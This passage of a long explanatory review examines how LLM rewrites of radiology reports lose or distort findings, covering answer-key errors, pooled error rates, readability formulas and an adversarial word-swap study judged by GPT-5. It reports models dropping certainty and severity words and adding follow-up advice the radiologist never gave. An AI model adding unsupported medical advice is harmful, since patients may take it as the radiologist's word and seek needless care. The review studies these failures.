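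Some of these omissions may matter. "No new nodules" is a separate finding from stable nodules, and in lung screening a new nodule can bring the next scan forward, though the absence of new nodules is arguably implied when a patient learns that her nodules are stable and that she can wait a year. Some family doctors would also want a long-term smoker to know about early changes in the aorta.

Two radiologists who read quickly and missed omissions could just as easily have given the same marks. No published source shows whether the radiologists read the ten test rewrites at all. To find out whether reviewers accepted an omission or overlooked it, the same people would have to use both methods on the same texts, then say whether they had noticed each omission they didn't list.

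The count may also depend on what readers are told to look for. The linguists who marked losses in simplified trial abstracts for Trienes and colleagues had no list of facts to work from, but their only task was to find losses, and they spent a median of 22 minutes on each text. They found between 4.1 and 5.7 losses per text on average. The closeness to 4.8 is a coincidence, since these were not radiology reports, but the result suggests that reading a text as a whole need not produce a number as small as 0.08. One reader can also miss much of what another would mark. When two linguists marked the same text, the passages they picked seldom matched exactly (0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical choices).

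### How the facts are split, and who writes the list

A percentage from a point-by-point check depends on where the checker draws the line between one fact and the next. Lyu and colleagues counted the five nodules as five facts, each with a size, a position and the word "stable". They could have counted "five stable nodules" as one fact. They could also have counted size, position and stability separately for every nodule, which makes fifteen. The table applies each choice to the same ten rewrites, assuming that stability always got through and size and position never did:

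| The five nodules count as | Facts in the report | Fully conveyed | Partly conveyed | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 21 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 22.9% | 1.0% |
| Five facts (published) | 25 | 55.2% | 24.8% | 19.2% | 0.8% |
| Fifteen facts | 35 | 53.7% | 3.4% | 42.3% | 0.6% |

The share of missing facts more than doubles between the middle row and the last, even though the rewrites have not changed. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both split their reports into facts by the same rule.

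Repetition can also inflate the count, because a checker who lists a repeated finding twice will count its omission twice. This happened with the largest nodule in Lyu's report. The impression in a radiology report restates the main findings, and in the consultation notes that Fox and colleagues studied, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

The list can also be wrong. One of the 25 facts is the patient's smoking history, which the original report gave as "30 pk-yr". In their preprint, Lyu and colleagues explain this as "30 packs a year", and the published list has "30 or more packs per year". The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *pack year* defines the measure as packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking. Thirty pack-years might therefore mean a pack a day for 30 years or two packs a day for 15, whereas 30 packs a year is about one pack every 12 days.

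Both "wrong" marks in the ten rewrites were for this fact. ChatGPT wrote that the patient smoked for 30 years, which is a guess, although it would be true for someone who smoked a pack a day. Another four rewrites were marked "fully conveyed" for the same fact. If those four repeated "30 packs per year", the marker approved a false statement four times, and the number of wrong facts should be six, not two. Lyu and colleagues do not say who did the marking. The error in the answer key barely changes the totals, but a point-by-point check can pass a false statement when the answer key contains the same error. A second clinician should check the answer key against the original report before anyone marks a rewrite.

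Errors in answer keys are common elsewhere. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written consultation notes, which researchers use as answer keys, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, and the notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these may be sensible editing, since a good note can leave things out. But researchers who use such a note as their answer key cannot detect the loss of anything the clinician had left out.

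Even with a sound list, the number of important omissions depends on how many people must agree that an omission matters. Lin and colleagues built software that flags possible omissions in LLM summaries of hospital stays, and had two clinicians judge 250 of its suggestions across 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. That is an average of 5.6 per summary if one clinician's judgment is enough, or 2.8 if both must agree. Clinicians seem to agree more easily on whether information is present than on whether it is important. In another part of the study, two clinicians marked how far sentences from the records appeared in a summary, and their agreement was fairly good, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

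### The pooled figures

The largest collection of results is a review by Alabed and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They searched three medical databases up to 11 November 2025, along with preprint servers. They screened 2,385 records and kept 38 studies in which an LLM had simplified radiology reports and people had judged the results. These studies covered 12,922 rewrites and 508 assessors, of whom 121 were clinicians and the rest patients or other lay people. Studies that used clinicians typically had three of them.

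The clinicians' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were these:

| Rating | Pooled mean | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.53 | 4.30–4.76 | 14 | 1,113 |
| Accuracy | 4.45 | 4.27–4.63 | 27 | 11,400 |
| Suitable to release to patients | 3.93 | 3.10–4.77 | 3 | 165 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 | 3.10–4.51 | 6 | 122 |

Clinicians may have found the rewrites nearly complete but hesitated to give them to patients. Alabed and colleagues link the lower ratings to worries about errors, over-simplification and patients' anxiety. However, the rows come from different sets of studies with different raters, and the figures for release and harm are based on few rewrites. Like any completeness rating, the 4.53 also can't be converted into a number of missing facts, and a high average can accompany many small omissions, as with Lyu's 4.27.

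The review's pooled rate for errors of any kind is 7.2% (confidence interval 5.1% to 10.0%). In the 13 studies behind it, 353 of 7,774 rewrites had errors, or 4.5%. The pooled rate is higher because it comes from a random-effects model, which gives small studies more weight than their share of the rewrites. Both rates count inaccurate and invented information as well as missing information, so neither is an omission rate.

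The 7.2% figure also counts faulty rewrites rather than lost facts, which makes a large difference. All ten of Lyu's test rewrites lost the sizes and positions of the nodules, so a strict point-by-point standard would give an error rate of 100% for that report. Based on the two radiologists' notes on the 138 rewrites, the rate could be at most 14.5%, if each of the 20 faults was in a different rewrite. The Munich radiologists' underlining gave 51%. The 7.2% is an average over studies that may have used quite different standards for what counts as an error.

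The 0.9% rate of clinically significant errors, those that could change diagnosis, treatment or follow-up, comes from 38 of 4,037 rewrites. The confidence interval is narrow (0.6% to 1.5%) because there were many rewrites, but they came from only two studies. The interval does not account for how much the rate would change with other hospitals, models or definitions of "significant".

Alabed and colleagues report very high heterogeneity across their analyses, meaning that results differed between studies by far more than chance would produce. They suggest many reasons, including the type of scan, the severity of disease, the rating scale and the version of the model. A pooled average of such different results describes the published literature, but a hospital could not use it to predict its own error rate. The model clearly matters. In studies of OpenAI's models, clinicians rated GPT-4's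 accuracy at 4.77 and the older GPT-3.5's at 4.09. These two groups may be mixed, however, because the review's table lists Lyu's 138 reports under GPT-4, although ChatGPT translated them in mid-February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Three models on the same sixty reports

Comparing models is easier when they rewrite the same reports and the same people check them. *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, from University Hospital Bonn, did this with 60 invented German reports, 15 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. The team gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, a closed model that runs on OpenAI's computers, and to two open-weight models, Llama-3-70b and Mixtral-8x22B. Developers publish the trained parameters of open-weight models, so a hospital can run them on its own servers and keep patients' data in the building.

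Two radiologists together reviewed the 180 rewrites, 60 from each model, and agreed on each error. GPT-4o made no errors that could harm a patient. Llama made five such errors in five rewrites (8.3%), and Mixtral made eight in six rewrites (10%). GPT-4o made one harmless inaccuracy, Llama made two and Mixtral made four.

The results favour GPT-4o, but the numbers are small. A model that made a harmful error in one rewrite out of twenty would still have about a 5% chance of producing 60 rewrites without one. The paper reports a p-value of 0.025 for the difference between GPT-4o and Llama, but an exact test comparing five faulty rewrites with none gives about 0.06. All three models date from mid-2024, so the ranking is weak evidence of how open and closed models compare in late 2026.

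The study is also a poor guide to omissions. The radiologists did not count them separately, and their main examples of harmful errors are changed diagnoses. The original reports also had little to omit, because they contained only an indication and an impression, with no findings section, and averaged 56 words. The rewrites averaged between 244 and 275 words.

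## Reading level: what is lost as the text gets easier

The studies behind these counts also produced rewrites of different difficulty, and one would expect the easier ones to lose more information. Researchers usually measure difficulty with a formula that gives the text a US school grade. Lee and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 Turbo could not reliably keep radiology reports accurate below an eleventh-grade level, which suits readers of 16 or 17. US guidance recommends writing patient material at least four grades lower. If Lee and colleagues are right, chatbots cannot yet write reports that are both easy enough for most patients and reliably correct. But the evidence for this limit is weaker than it looks, partly because of what the formulas measure.

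### What the grade formula counts

The Flesch-Kincaid grade depends on three counts:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, developed a reading-grade formula for the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people using them. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the readers could fill at least 35% of the gaps. They then fitted the formula to predict this grade from sentence and word length.

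The first line of the impression in the invented lung-screening report is "New right upper lobe nodule, probably benign." It has 7 words and 12 syllables in one sentence, so its grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × (12 ÷ 7) − 15.59, or 7.4. A plain rewrite that keeps every fact has 17 words and 20 syllables, which gives 4.9. Small changes to either text show what the formula leaves out:

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
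|---|---|---|---|---|
| New right upper lobe nodule, probably benign. | 7 | 1 | 12 | 7.4 |
| The same line without "probably benign" | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2.9 |
| The same line without "new" | 6 | 1 | 11 | 8.4 |
| There is a new spot at the top of your right lung, and it is probably harmless. | 17 | 1 | 20 | 4.9 |
| The same rewrite with "harmful" for "harmless" | 17 | 1 | 20 | 4.9 |
| There is a new spot at the top of your right lung. It is probably harmless. | 16 | 2 | 19 | 1.5 |

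Changing "harmless" to "harmful" reverses the message but doesn't change the reading grade. Deleting the radiologist's reassurance lowers the grade by four and a half years, while deleting "new", which means the patient needs the next scan sooner, raises it by one. The radiologist's own line already scores at seventh grade because it is short, though few twelve-year-olds could explain what a benign nodule is.

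Putting a full stop in the middle of the rewrite lowers its reading level by more than three grades. Kincaid and colleagues pointed out that writers can easily lower the score this way. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested whether a lower score helps the reader. They used fixed rules to simplify the words and sentences of eight passages, which lowered the average grade from 11.3 to 5.5. In five experiments, Navy recruits understood the easier passages hardly any better. The only exception was that weaker readers answering from memory did better when the vocabulary alone was simplified, which was the revision that lowered the grade least. Radiology vocabulary is much further from everyday speech, so plain words may well help more there, but the grade is a poor guide to how much.

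The formula isn't very precise either. Kincaid and colleagues say that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but their own results were less accurate than that. For 13 of their 18 passages, the new formula was off from the tested grade by more than one grade, and the average error was about two grades. Alabed and colleagues point out that radiology reports are even harder to score because abbreviations, numbers and odd punctuation make it unclear where a word or sentence ends. When Lee and colleagues applied four formulas to the same 500 original reports, the median grade ranged from 11.7 to 14.2, depending on the formula.

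### The levels that guidance recommends

According to Lee and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health advises writing patient material at a sixth- to seventh-grade level, and the American Medical Association recommends fifth to sixth. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (2026) gives sixth grade or below for both. American sixth-graders are 11 or 12 years old. Even that level may be too hard for many adults. Alabed and colleagues cite an average reading age of about nine in the UK.

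Chatbots make text easier when asked, but they often miss the level requested. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (2026), a review of 31 studies, found that all the models had trouble hitting a set grade, and that GPT models had the most trouble with fifth grade. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* (2025), prompts that only asked for simpler radiology reports gave a median grade of 11.3, compared with about 6 for prompts that asked for a particular grade. Models can also undershoot higher targets. In *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication* (2026), a request for eleventh-grade text produced text that measured 10.1. A study's "grade 11" can therefore mean either the grade requested in the prompt, as it does for Lee and colleagues, or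 the measured grade of the resulting text.

### Seventeen versions of each report

Lee and colleagues randomly selected 500 reports of CT and MRI scans performed at one referral hospital between February and April 2024, 50 from each of ten radiologists. The reports covered the chest, abdomen, brain and neck, and spine and joints. The team removed the clinical background and the comparison with earlier scans and gave the rest to GPT-4 Turbo. The whole prompt was "Transform this radiology report to reading grade level", followed by a number from 1 to 17. This produced 8,500 rewrites, one for each report at each grade level. The team chose "transform" because they feared that "simplify" would lead the model to drop details.

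Each radiologist then scored the rewrites of ten of their own reports, giving up to five points each for meaning, word choice and grammar. The team called a rewrite accurate if it scored at least 13 out of 15, the median score for grades 1 to 13. At grade 13, which is close to the level of the original reports, 97% of the rewrites met that threshold, compared with 89% at grade 10 and 68% at grade 7. Asking for text harder than grade 13 did not improve accuracy further.

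One spine report, which the article prints in several versions, shows what changed along the way. The last of its eight findings was three old fractures:

| Version | Measured Flesch-Kincaid grade | Words | Score | The old fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4 | 81 | – | "Old compression of T8, T10, T12 vertebral bodies" |
| Grade 7 | 6.6 | 141 | 10 | "Older squished bones in the middle back at three different levels" |
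| Grade 11 | 9.4 | 200 | 15 | Old compression fractures of the eighth, tenth and twelfth thoracic vertebrae |
| Grade 13 | 12.3 | 220 | 15 | The same three vertebrae, in words and as T8, T10 and T12 |

A patient with the grade 7 version knows how many bones are affected but couldn't tell a new doctor which ones, and might not realise that "squished" means broken. This version also changed the spinal cord to "nerves" and a lower-back bone to a neck bone. The radiologist who scored it gave it two points for meaning and five for grammar.

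The radiologists also judged whether the changes in the grade 7 rewrites could alter the patient's care, for example by affecting follow-up or the choice of treatment. They found that 20 of the 100 rewrites had changes that could. Eight of these had wording that was too general, seven had omissions and seven had incorrect conversions, with some rewrites in more than one category. Lee and colleagues describe bleeding brain metastases that were rewritten as harmless spots of bleeding. The liver rewrite that left out a possible metastasis also comes from their grade 7 set.

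All 20 dangerous rewrites at this level were among the 32 that had scored below 13, so the cut-off did separate them out. But the sample was probably harder than a hospital's ordinary work, because only five of the 100 original reports were normal, and a chatbot has fewer ways to go wrong when the scan shows nothing abnormal.

### Whether grade 11 is the lowest safe level

To find the lowest acceptable reading level, Lee and colleagues started at grade 13 and worked down until the share of accurate rewrites differed significantly from the share at grade 13. That happened at grade 10, so they set the limit at grade 11.

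A limit defined this way depends on the number of reports, even when the chatbot's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that 3% of rewrites stop being accurate between grade 13 and grade 11, and that none improve. In a sample of 100 reports, this loss could easily be chance (p = 0.25, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up a quarter of the time if the grade made no difference). In a sample of 500, the same loss would be 15 rewrites, with a p-value far below 0.001, and the limit would move up to grade 12 or 13. In a sample of 50, even the drop that Lee and colleagues found at grade 10 would be only four rewrites and would not be significant, so the limit would move down.

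The lowest acceptable reading level also depends on the test used. When the team compared the radiologists' scores directly, instead of the share that reached 13 points, grade 12 was significantly worse than grade 13. That test puts the limit at grade 13, which is hardly a simplification.

Lee and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0001 for the drop from 97% to 89%, which is also puzzling. If there was one rating for each of the 100 reports, neither of the tests they name can produce a value much below 0.005, even if eight rewrites got worse and none got better. The radiologists repeated their ratings after two months, and Lee and colleagues may have included this second round, but they do not say so.

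Lee and colleagues found the same limit using PubMed-BERTScore, a version of the BERTScore software trained on medical abstracts. The share of rewrites scoring above the cut-off fell from 95% at grade 13 to 68% at grade 10. This adds little support for the limit, because such scores measure how closely a rewrite resembles the original, not how accurate it is. Scores were highest at grade 13, the level nearest to the originals, and lower for both easier and harder rewrites, although the radiologists saw no loss of accuracy in the harder ones.

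"Accurate" is also a loose label, because a rewrite with perfect grammar and word choice needed only three points out of five for meaning to reach the cut-off score of 13. The radiologists looked for changes that could alter care only at grade 7, so the number at grade 11 is unknown. If rewrites below the cut-off were as likely to contain such changes at other grades as at grade 7, about seven in 100 rewrites could have altered care at grade 10 and about two in 100 at grade 13. Even two in 100 is not clearly safe, and neither estimate gives an obvious reason to set the limit at that grade.

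The radiologists who scored the rewrites had written the original reports. Knowing exactly what each phrase meant helped them catch errors, but they may also have marked down any departure from their own wording, a possible bias that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The paper presents a grade 11 reading level as a limit of current technology, not an ideal. The study tested one model from April 2024 with a one-sentence prompt.

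Other models and training methods may well have a lower limit. In *MedReadCtrl* (2025), people who compared texts at second- and fifth-grade levels rated a model trained to control reading level as more clinically accurate than GPT-4. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on 400 questions about eye health posted under YouTube videos. When the prompt set a reading level to match the question, the share of factually correct answers barely fell, from 100% to 99.75% for GPT 5.2 and from 98.75% to 98.25% for Gemini 3. Completeness fell slightly more, from 2.91 to 2.80 out of 3 for both. A smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20b, was less accurate throughout, and the added instruction seemed to hurt its answers more.

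These results make a fixed limit at grade 11 less plausible for newer models, but they don't refute it for radiology. Answering a question is easier than rewriting a report, because an answer doesn't have to include a fixed set of facts. Other language models did most of the marking, and their judgments of completeness agreed only moderately with an ophthalmologist's.

### How the pooled studies reached grade 7

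The studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled seem to contradict Lee and colleagues more directly. On average, their rewrites came out close to the recommended level:

| Scan | Original reports | Simplified reports |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| X-ray | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| MRI | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Clinicians nevertheless rated the accuracy of the review's rewrites at 4.45 out of 5. This conflicts with Lee's results less than it appears to. Lee's cut-off of 13 out of 15 is an average of 4.33 per question, so a set of rewrites could average 4.45 even if a third of them fell below it. The reading grades and accuracy ratings also come from overlapping but different groups of studies, so the easiest rewrites were not necessarily the ones clinicians rated highly.

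The rates of serious error are harder to reconcile. Lee's 20% at grade 7 is far above the review's 0.9% for clinically significant errors, even allowing for the fact that the 0.9% comes from two studies and that most of Lee's reports were abnormal. Another likely reason for the gap is how the models simplified the reports. Alabed and colleagues found that simplified reports were often longer than the originals because the models added definitions, explanations and analogies.

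Adding an explanation lowers the grade even if every hard word stays. "No pleural effusion" has three words and six syllables, which gives a grade of 9.2. A rewrite might say, "There is no pleural effusion. This means that no fluid has built up in the space around your lungs." The medical term is still there, but the short words around it lower the average number of syllables per word, and the grade falls to 3.0. Deleting the finding would also have lowered the report's grade, so a lower grade doesn't show whether the hard words were explained or removed.

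For the spine report, GPT-4 Turbo seems to have explained less when Lee and colleagues asked for an easier text. The grade 7 version was 59 words shorter than the grade 11 version. Across the study, word counts tended to fall with the requested grade, but the relationship was weak. The model seems to have met the lower target partly by using vaguer words, such as "nerves" for the spinal cord, instead of keeping the exact term and explaining it.

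The authors of a study of back scans came close to testing this. In *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging*, GPT-4 rewrote 93 MRI reports, and a spine surgeon found a major omission in 33 of them. The team then took the 57 rewrites with any fault and had GPT-4 write them again, this time with examples of good rewrites in the prompt:

| The 57 reports | Plain prompt | Prompt with examples |
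|---|---|---|
| Measured grade | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Average words | 381 | 455 |
| Rewrites with a major omission | 33 (58%) | 4 (7%) |

Nearly all the major omissions disappeared, while the reading level rose by half a grade, which is within the formula's margin of error, and the text grew by about 75 words. The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team retested only the reports that had gone badly and a single surgeon did all the marking. Still, the plain prompt's omissions must have been avoidable at that reading level.

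### What the extra words cost

A longer text takes more time and effort to read, and the people who most need an easy text are often the slowest readers. Alabed and colleagues warn that added explanation can overload patients and gives clinicians more to check before release. Rewrites don't have to be longer than the originals. In Lyu and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's versions were on average a fifth to a quarter shorter than the original reports. The spine rewrites from the plain prompt were about as long as their originals.

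Explanations of normal results can make up much of the added length. The explanation of "no pleural effusion" above uses 19 words on something the patient doesn't have. If a rewrite explained each of her three normal results at that length, the woman with the lung nodule would read nearly 60 words about them alongside the one finding that calls for another scan.

Clinicians do not always consider the longer version more complete. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (2026) compared summaries of 60 cancer reports with full-length simplified versions. For the 30 lung cancer reports, radiologists rated the summaries higher for readability, factual correctness and completeness. They may have judged completeness by whether the important findings stood out, or the longer texts may have contained more mistakes. The pattern differed for the 30 bowel cancer reports, so the best length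 may depend on the disease and on how the original is written.

Summaries can also omit findings. In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* (2026), a tool summarized 100 CT reports from patients with bowel cancer. It included every cancer finding and everything else that needed action, but left out minor incidental findings from 39 reports, including kidney cysts in nine and lung lesions in six. The article describes these omissions as having little clinical impact, which is easier to accept for a kidney cyst than for a lung lesion in someone with bowel cancer.

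## Certainty, severity and location: the small words that go missing

A simplified report can mention every finding and still lose the word that decides what the patient should do about it. In these invented pairs, the rewrite drops or changes one small word or phrase:

| Kind of word | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("suspicious") | There is a suspicious lump in the left breast. | There is a lump in the left breast. |
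| Certainty ("cannot exclude") | The scan cannot exclude appendicitis. | The scan shows appendicitis. |
| Severity ("mild") | There is mild narrowing of the spinal canal. | There is narrowing of the spinal canal. |
| Location ("adjacent") | The tumour is adjacent to the artery. | The tumour is in the artery. |

The woman with the lump may not realise that she needs a biopsy, the patient with a sore abdomen may expect an operation, and the person with the narrowed spine can't tell how worried to be. A surgeon can often remove a tumour that lies beside an artery, but may have to leave one that has grown into it. da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, suggest that radiologists describe contact between a tumour and a blood vessel cautiously because a firm statement can change the whole treatment.

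### How much the wording is worth

The certainty expressed in a report can indicate how likely the patient is to have the disease. Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, compared the wording of 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. Appendicitis was present in 0.8% of patients whose report ruled it out, 35.5% of those whose report used a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot be excluded", and 95.2% of those whose report was positive. If a chatbot rewrote every report in the middle group as "you have appendicitis", it would be wrong for about two patients in three. The Munich rewrite that turned a possible glioblastoma into a definite one was an error of this kind.

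Even copying the radiologist's phrase exactly may not be enough, because patients may read it differently. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) covers a survey in which 115 patients and 59 radiologists estimated the chance of cancer implied by ten phrases. For "suspicious for metastatic disease", the median radiologist chose 51–75% and the median patient 26–50%. For "probably metastatic disease", the median patient chose 100%, higher than the radiologists' answer. Doctors also disagree with each other in da Silva's survey, where radiologists ranked "suspicious" well above "possible" as a sign that a diagnosis was right, while the doctors who order scans ranked it slightly below "possible".

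Sometimes the original wording is misleading. According to *Potential miscommunication of risk*, the standard wording for prostate MRI describes significant cancer as "equivocal" when the real chance is 11% and as "likely" when it is 37%. Radiologists also hedge to protect themselves. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, separates honest doubt from hedging, "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". Dropping a purely defensive hedge would lose nothing, but a chatbot has only the text and can't reliably tell which hedges are defensive. It is safest for the simplified report to be as certain as the original, even where the original is flawed.

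### Changing a word to see whether the summary changes

In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, experts gave most rewrites top marks for accuracy and completeness and saw little potential to mislead. But they rated each text as a whole, so their ratings would not show whether an adjective was missing.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues at Stanford (2026) changed individual words in radiology reports and checked whether the changes reached the patient's summary. If "mild" becomes "severe" in the report and the summary stays the same, the summary isn't conveying severity.

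The team began with a dictionary of 247 terms, each with alternatives that would change a report's meaning. The terms included diseases, body parts, locations, expressions of certainty and descriptors such as "mild". Software proposed the alternatives and a radiologist checked them. The team used the dictionary to alter the impressions of 13,801 CT and MRI reports, then drew 300 of these for the main test: 100 abdominal CTs, 100 chest CTs and 100 MRIs.

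Each of the 300 impressions had five altered versions. One version had a single word changed, another had up to four and a third had up to sixteen. The fourth omitted the conclusion with the most medical terms, and the fifth omitted up to three conclusions. Six LLMs then summarized the original and altered impressions for patients, using two prompts, which gave 18,000 comparisons.

No team of radiologists could read that many summaries, so Paschali and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to mark them. Researchers call this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge". GPT-5 first listed the condition, location, severity and certainty of every finding in the original and altered impressions. Then it compared the lists with the summaries and answered four questions:

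- Did the summary of the altered report preserve the facts that nobody had changed?
- Did it reflect the changes fully, partly or not at all?
- Did it convey the right degree of certainty?
- Did it add anything?

In the paper's example, the original impression was "Mild gallbladder wall thickening, with no evidence of cholecystitis" (inflammation of the gallbladder). The team changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". The summary of the altered version said, "There is severe thickening of your gallbladder wall, and inflammation cannot be ruled out." It got full marks because it kept the unaltered finding of a thickened wall, included both changes, matched the altered report's certainty and added nothing new. If it had mentioned only a thickened wall that might be inflamed, it would have left out the change from "mild" to "severe".

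In a chest CT report from the paper's supplement, the team changed the enlargement of some lymph nodes from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", so the patient would not learn that the enlargement was marked. GPT-5 still scored the summary as factually faithful, because the faithfulness question covers only the facts the team left unchanged.

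### Which changes disappeared

The two models that GPT-5 rated most faithful missed these shares of the changes:

| Changed word | Changes tested | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | 1,048 | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 382 | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptor | 1,558 | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 1,256 | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| *Single words:* | | | |
| "suspicious" | 46 | 52.2% | 58.7% |
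| "adjacent" | 78 | 26.9% | 32.1% |
| "substantial" | 228 | 23.7% | 26.8% |

GPT-5-mini missed a changed body part, certainty word or descriptor two to three times as often as a changed disease. This makes sense if the models build a summary around the disease name and treat the surrounding words as detail. A patient who checked only whether the summary named the right disease would not notice these other changes.

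Paschali and colleagues class "suspicious" as a descriptor, although radiologists mostly use it to say how sure they are. Counting it as certainty wording instead would raise GPT-5-mini's miss rate for certainty from 22.3% to 25.5%. The 52.2% miss rate for the word itself is uncertain. Every total in the table is even, which suggests that the team counted each change twice, once for each prompt. If so, the rate is based on only 23 changes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

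Most of the altered reports had more than one changed word, so summaries reflected every change less often than these percentages suggest. GPT-5-mini's summaries reflected all the changes in about 40% of cases, only some in a little over 40%, and none in about 18%.

The models seemed to do much better when the team deleted whole conclusions. GPT-5-mini's summaries reflected the deletion in 87–90% of cases, and Claude's in 89–90%. But a model can't summarize a conclusion it never received, so this result is little help in judging how often models omit conclusions that are in the report.

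The smaller open models did worse. After word changes, GPT-5-mini preserved all the unaltered facts in 85–86% of its summaries, compared with 70–76% for Claude and 67–71% for MedGemma, Google's open medical model. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, the smallest of the six, did so in less than half. In one of the supplement's examples, the larger Llama 3.3 correctly reflected a change from clots in both lungs to clots in one, but put them in "the smaller airways" instead of the arteries.

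### Advice the radiologist never gave

After word changes, 28–30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries contained an addition, as did 35–36% of Claude's, about 42% of MedGemma's and more than 60% of those from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. After deletions, GPT-5-mini's rate was 14–18%.

To find out what the models were adding, the team examined 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries that two radiologists had also marked. In 66 of them, at least two of the three markers (the radiologists and GPT-5) had found an addition. The team counted 100 separate additions in these 66 summaries and sorted them by hand:

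| Type of addition | Number |
|---|---|
| Follow-up advice | 45 |
| Reasoning | 15 |
| Words expressing confidence | 12 |
| Other details | 11 |
| Descriptors | 9 |
| Locations | 6 |
| Diseases | 2 |
| Body parts | 0 |

The models rarely invented a disease. Unsupported follow-up advice is less alarming, but it can still do harm. In the fictional lung-screening report, the radiologist recommended no follow-up for the spot in the woman's liver because it was likely a cyst. If her summary said that her doctor might want another liver scan, she could reasonably ask for one. McCoubrie calls guidance "a minefield" even for radiologists, who often know little of the patient's history, and warns that insecure doctors may feel legal pressure to act on a suggestion. An LLM usually knows even less, and its suggestion would appear to her to come from the radiologist.

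Neither 28–30% nor 66 out of 105 is a good estimate for ordinary reports. The rate of additions rose with the number of changed words, so some additions may have been attempts to make sense of muddled text. GPT-5 could also have missed additions, because its instructions define an addition as something absent from all three of the other texts, which seem to include the tested model's own summary of the original report. If a model gave the same unsupported advice in both summaries, GPT-5 might not have counted it. This may partly explain why additions were much more common in the 105 summaries that radiologists read, though those summaries may also have been harder cases.

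### Whether to trust the judge

The two trainee radiologists marked the 105 summaries to test GPT-5 as a judge. Paschali and colleagues measured agreement with the macro-F1 score. For each possible answer, such as "yes, there is an addition", F1 is twice the number of summaries to which both markers gave that answer, divided by the total number of times the two of them gave it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all possible answers, and 1 means perfect agreement.

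Suppose two markers each fail five summaries out of 100, but never the same ones. They agree on the 90 that both pass. F1 is 0.95 for "pass" (2 × 90 ÷ 190) and 0 for "fail", so macro-F1, their average, is 0.47. The score is low because the markers never agree on which summaries are bad, and that is what a hospital would most want to know.

Two people who answered at random, giving each answer equally often as the other, would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question and 0.33 on a question with three answers. The results look modest beside those figures:

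| Question | Score by chance | Between the radiologists | GPT-5 and each radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered facts preserved | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.52 and 0.59 |
| Certainty preserved | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.52 |
| Changes reflected (three answers) | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.61 and 0.59 |
| Additions | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.52 |
| Overall | – | 0.53 | 0.55 and 0.56 |

Paschali and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other. That is true, but on certainty and additions the radiologists agreed no better than chance, so matching them there is weak evidence that GPT-5 judged well. The scores for reflecting changes are more trustworthy. The miss rates come from a closely related task, in which GPT-5 listed the differences between the two summaries and software matched its list to the planted changes. These rates could be too high, because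 the software looked for the changed word itself and may have counted a change as missed when GPT-5 described it in other words. They could also be too low, because GPT-5's instructions mention the planted changes, which may have made them easier to find.

When the team repeated the marking with MedGemma as judge, diseases were again among the changes least often missed, while descriptors, body parts and certainty wording were again among the most often missed. But MedGemma rated its own summaries highest and put Qwen 3 among the most faithful models, although GPT-5 had rated fewer than half of Qwen 3's summaries faithful. The finding about which changes are missed is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the models. GPT-5's ratings may also be biased towards GPT-5-mini, since OpenAI made both.

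The edits are artificial. Swapping "mild" for "severe" usually produces a report that a radiologist could have written, but swapping "embolus" (a clot) for "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue), or 1.5 cm for 3.3 mm, may not. Paschali and colleagues included unlikely swaps on purpose, partly to imitate dictation errors, but a model that changes an odd phrase in an altered report might copy a sensible one correctly. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), an LLM was told to plant errors while keeping each report clinically plausible. Paschali and colleagues avoided that method because an LLM can make other mistakes while planting errors.

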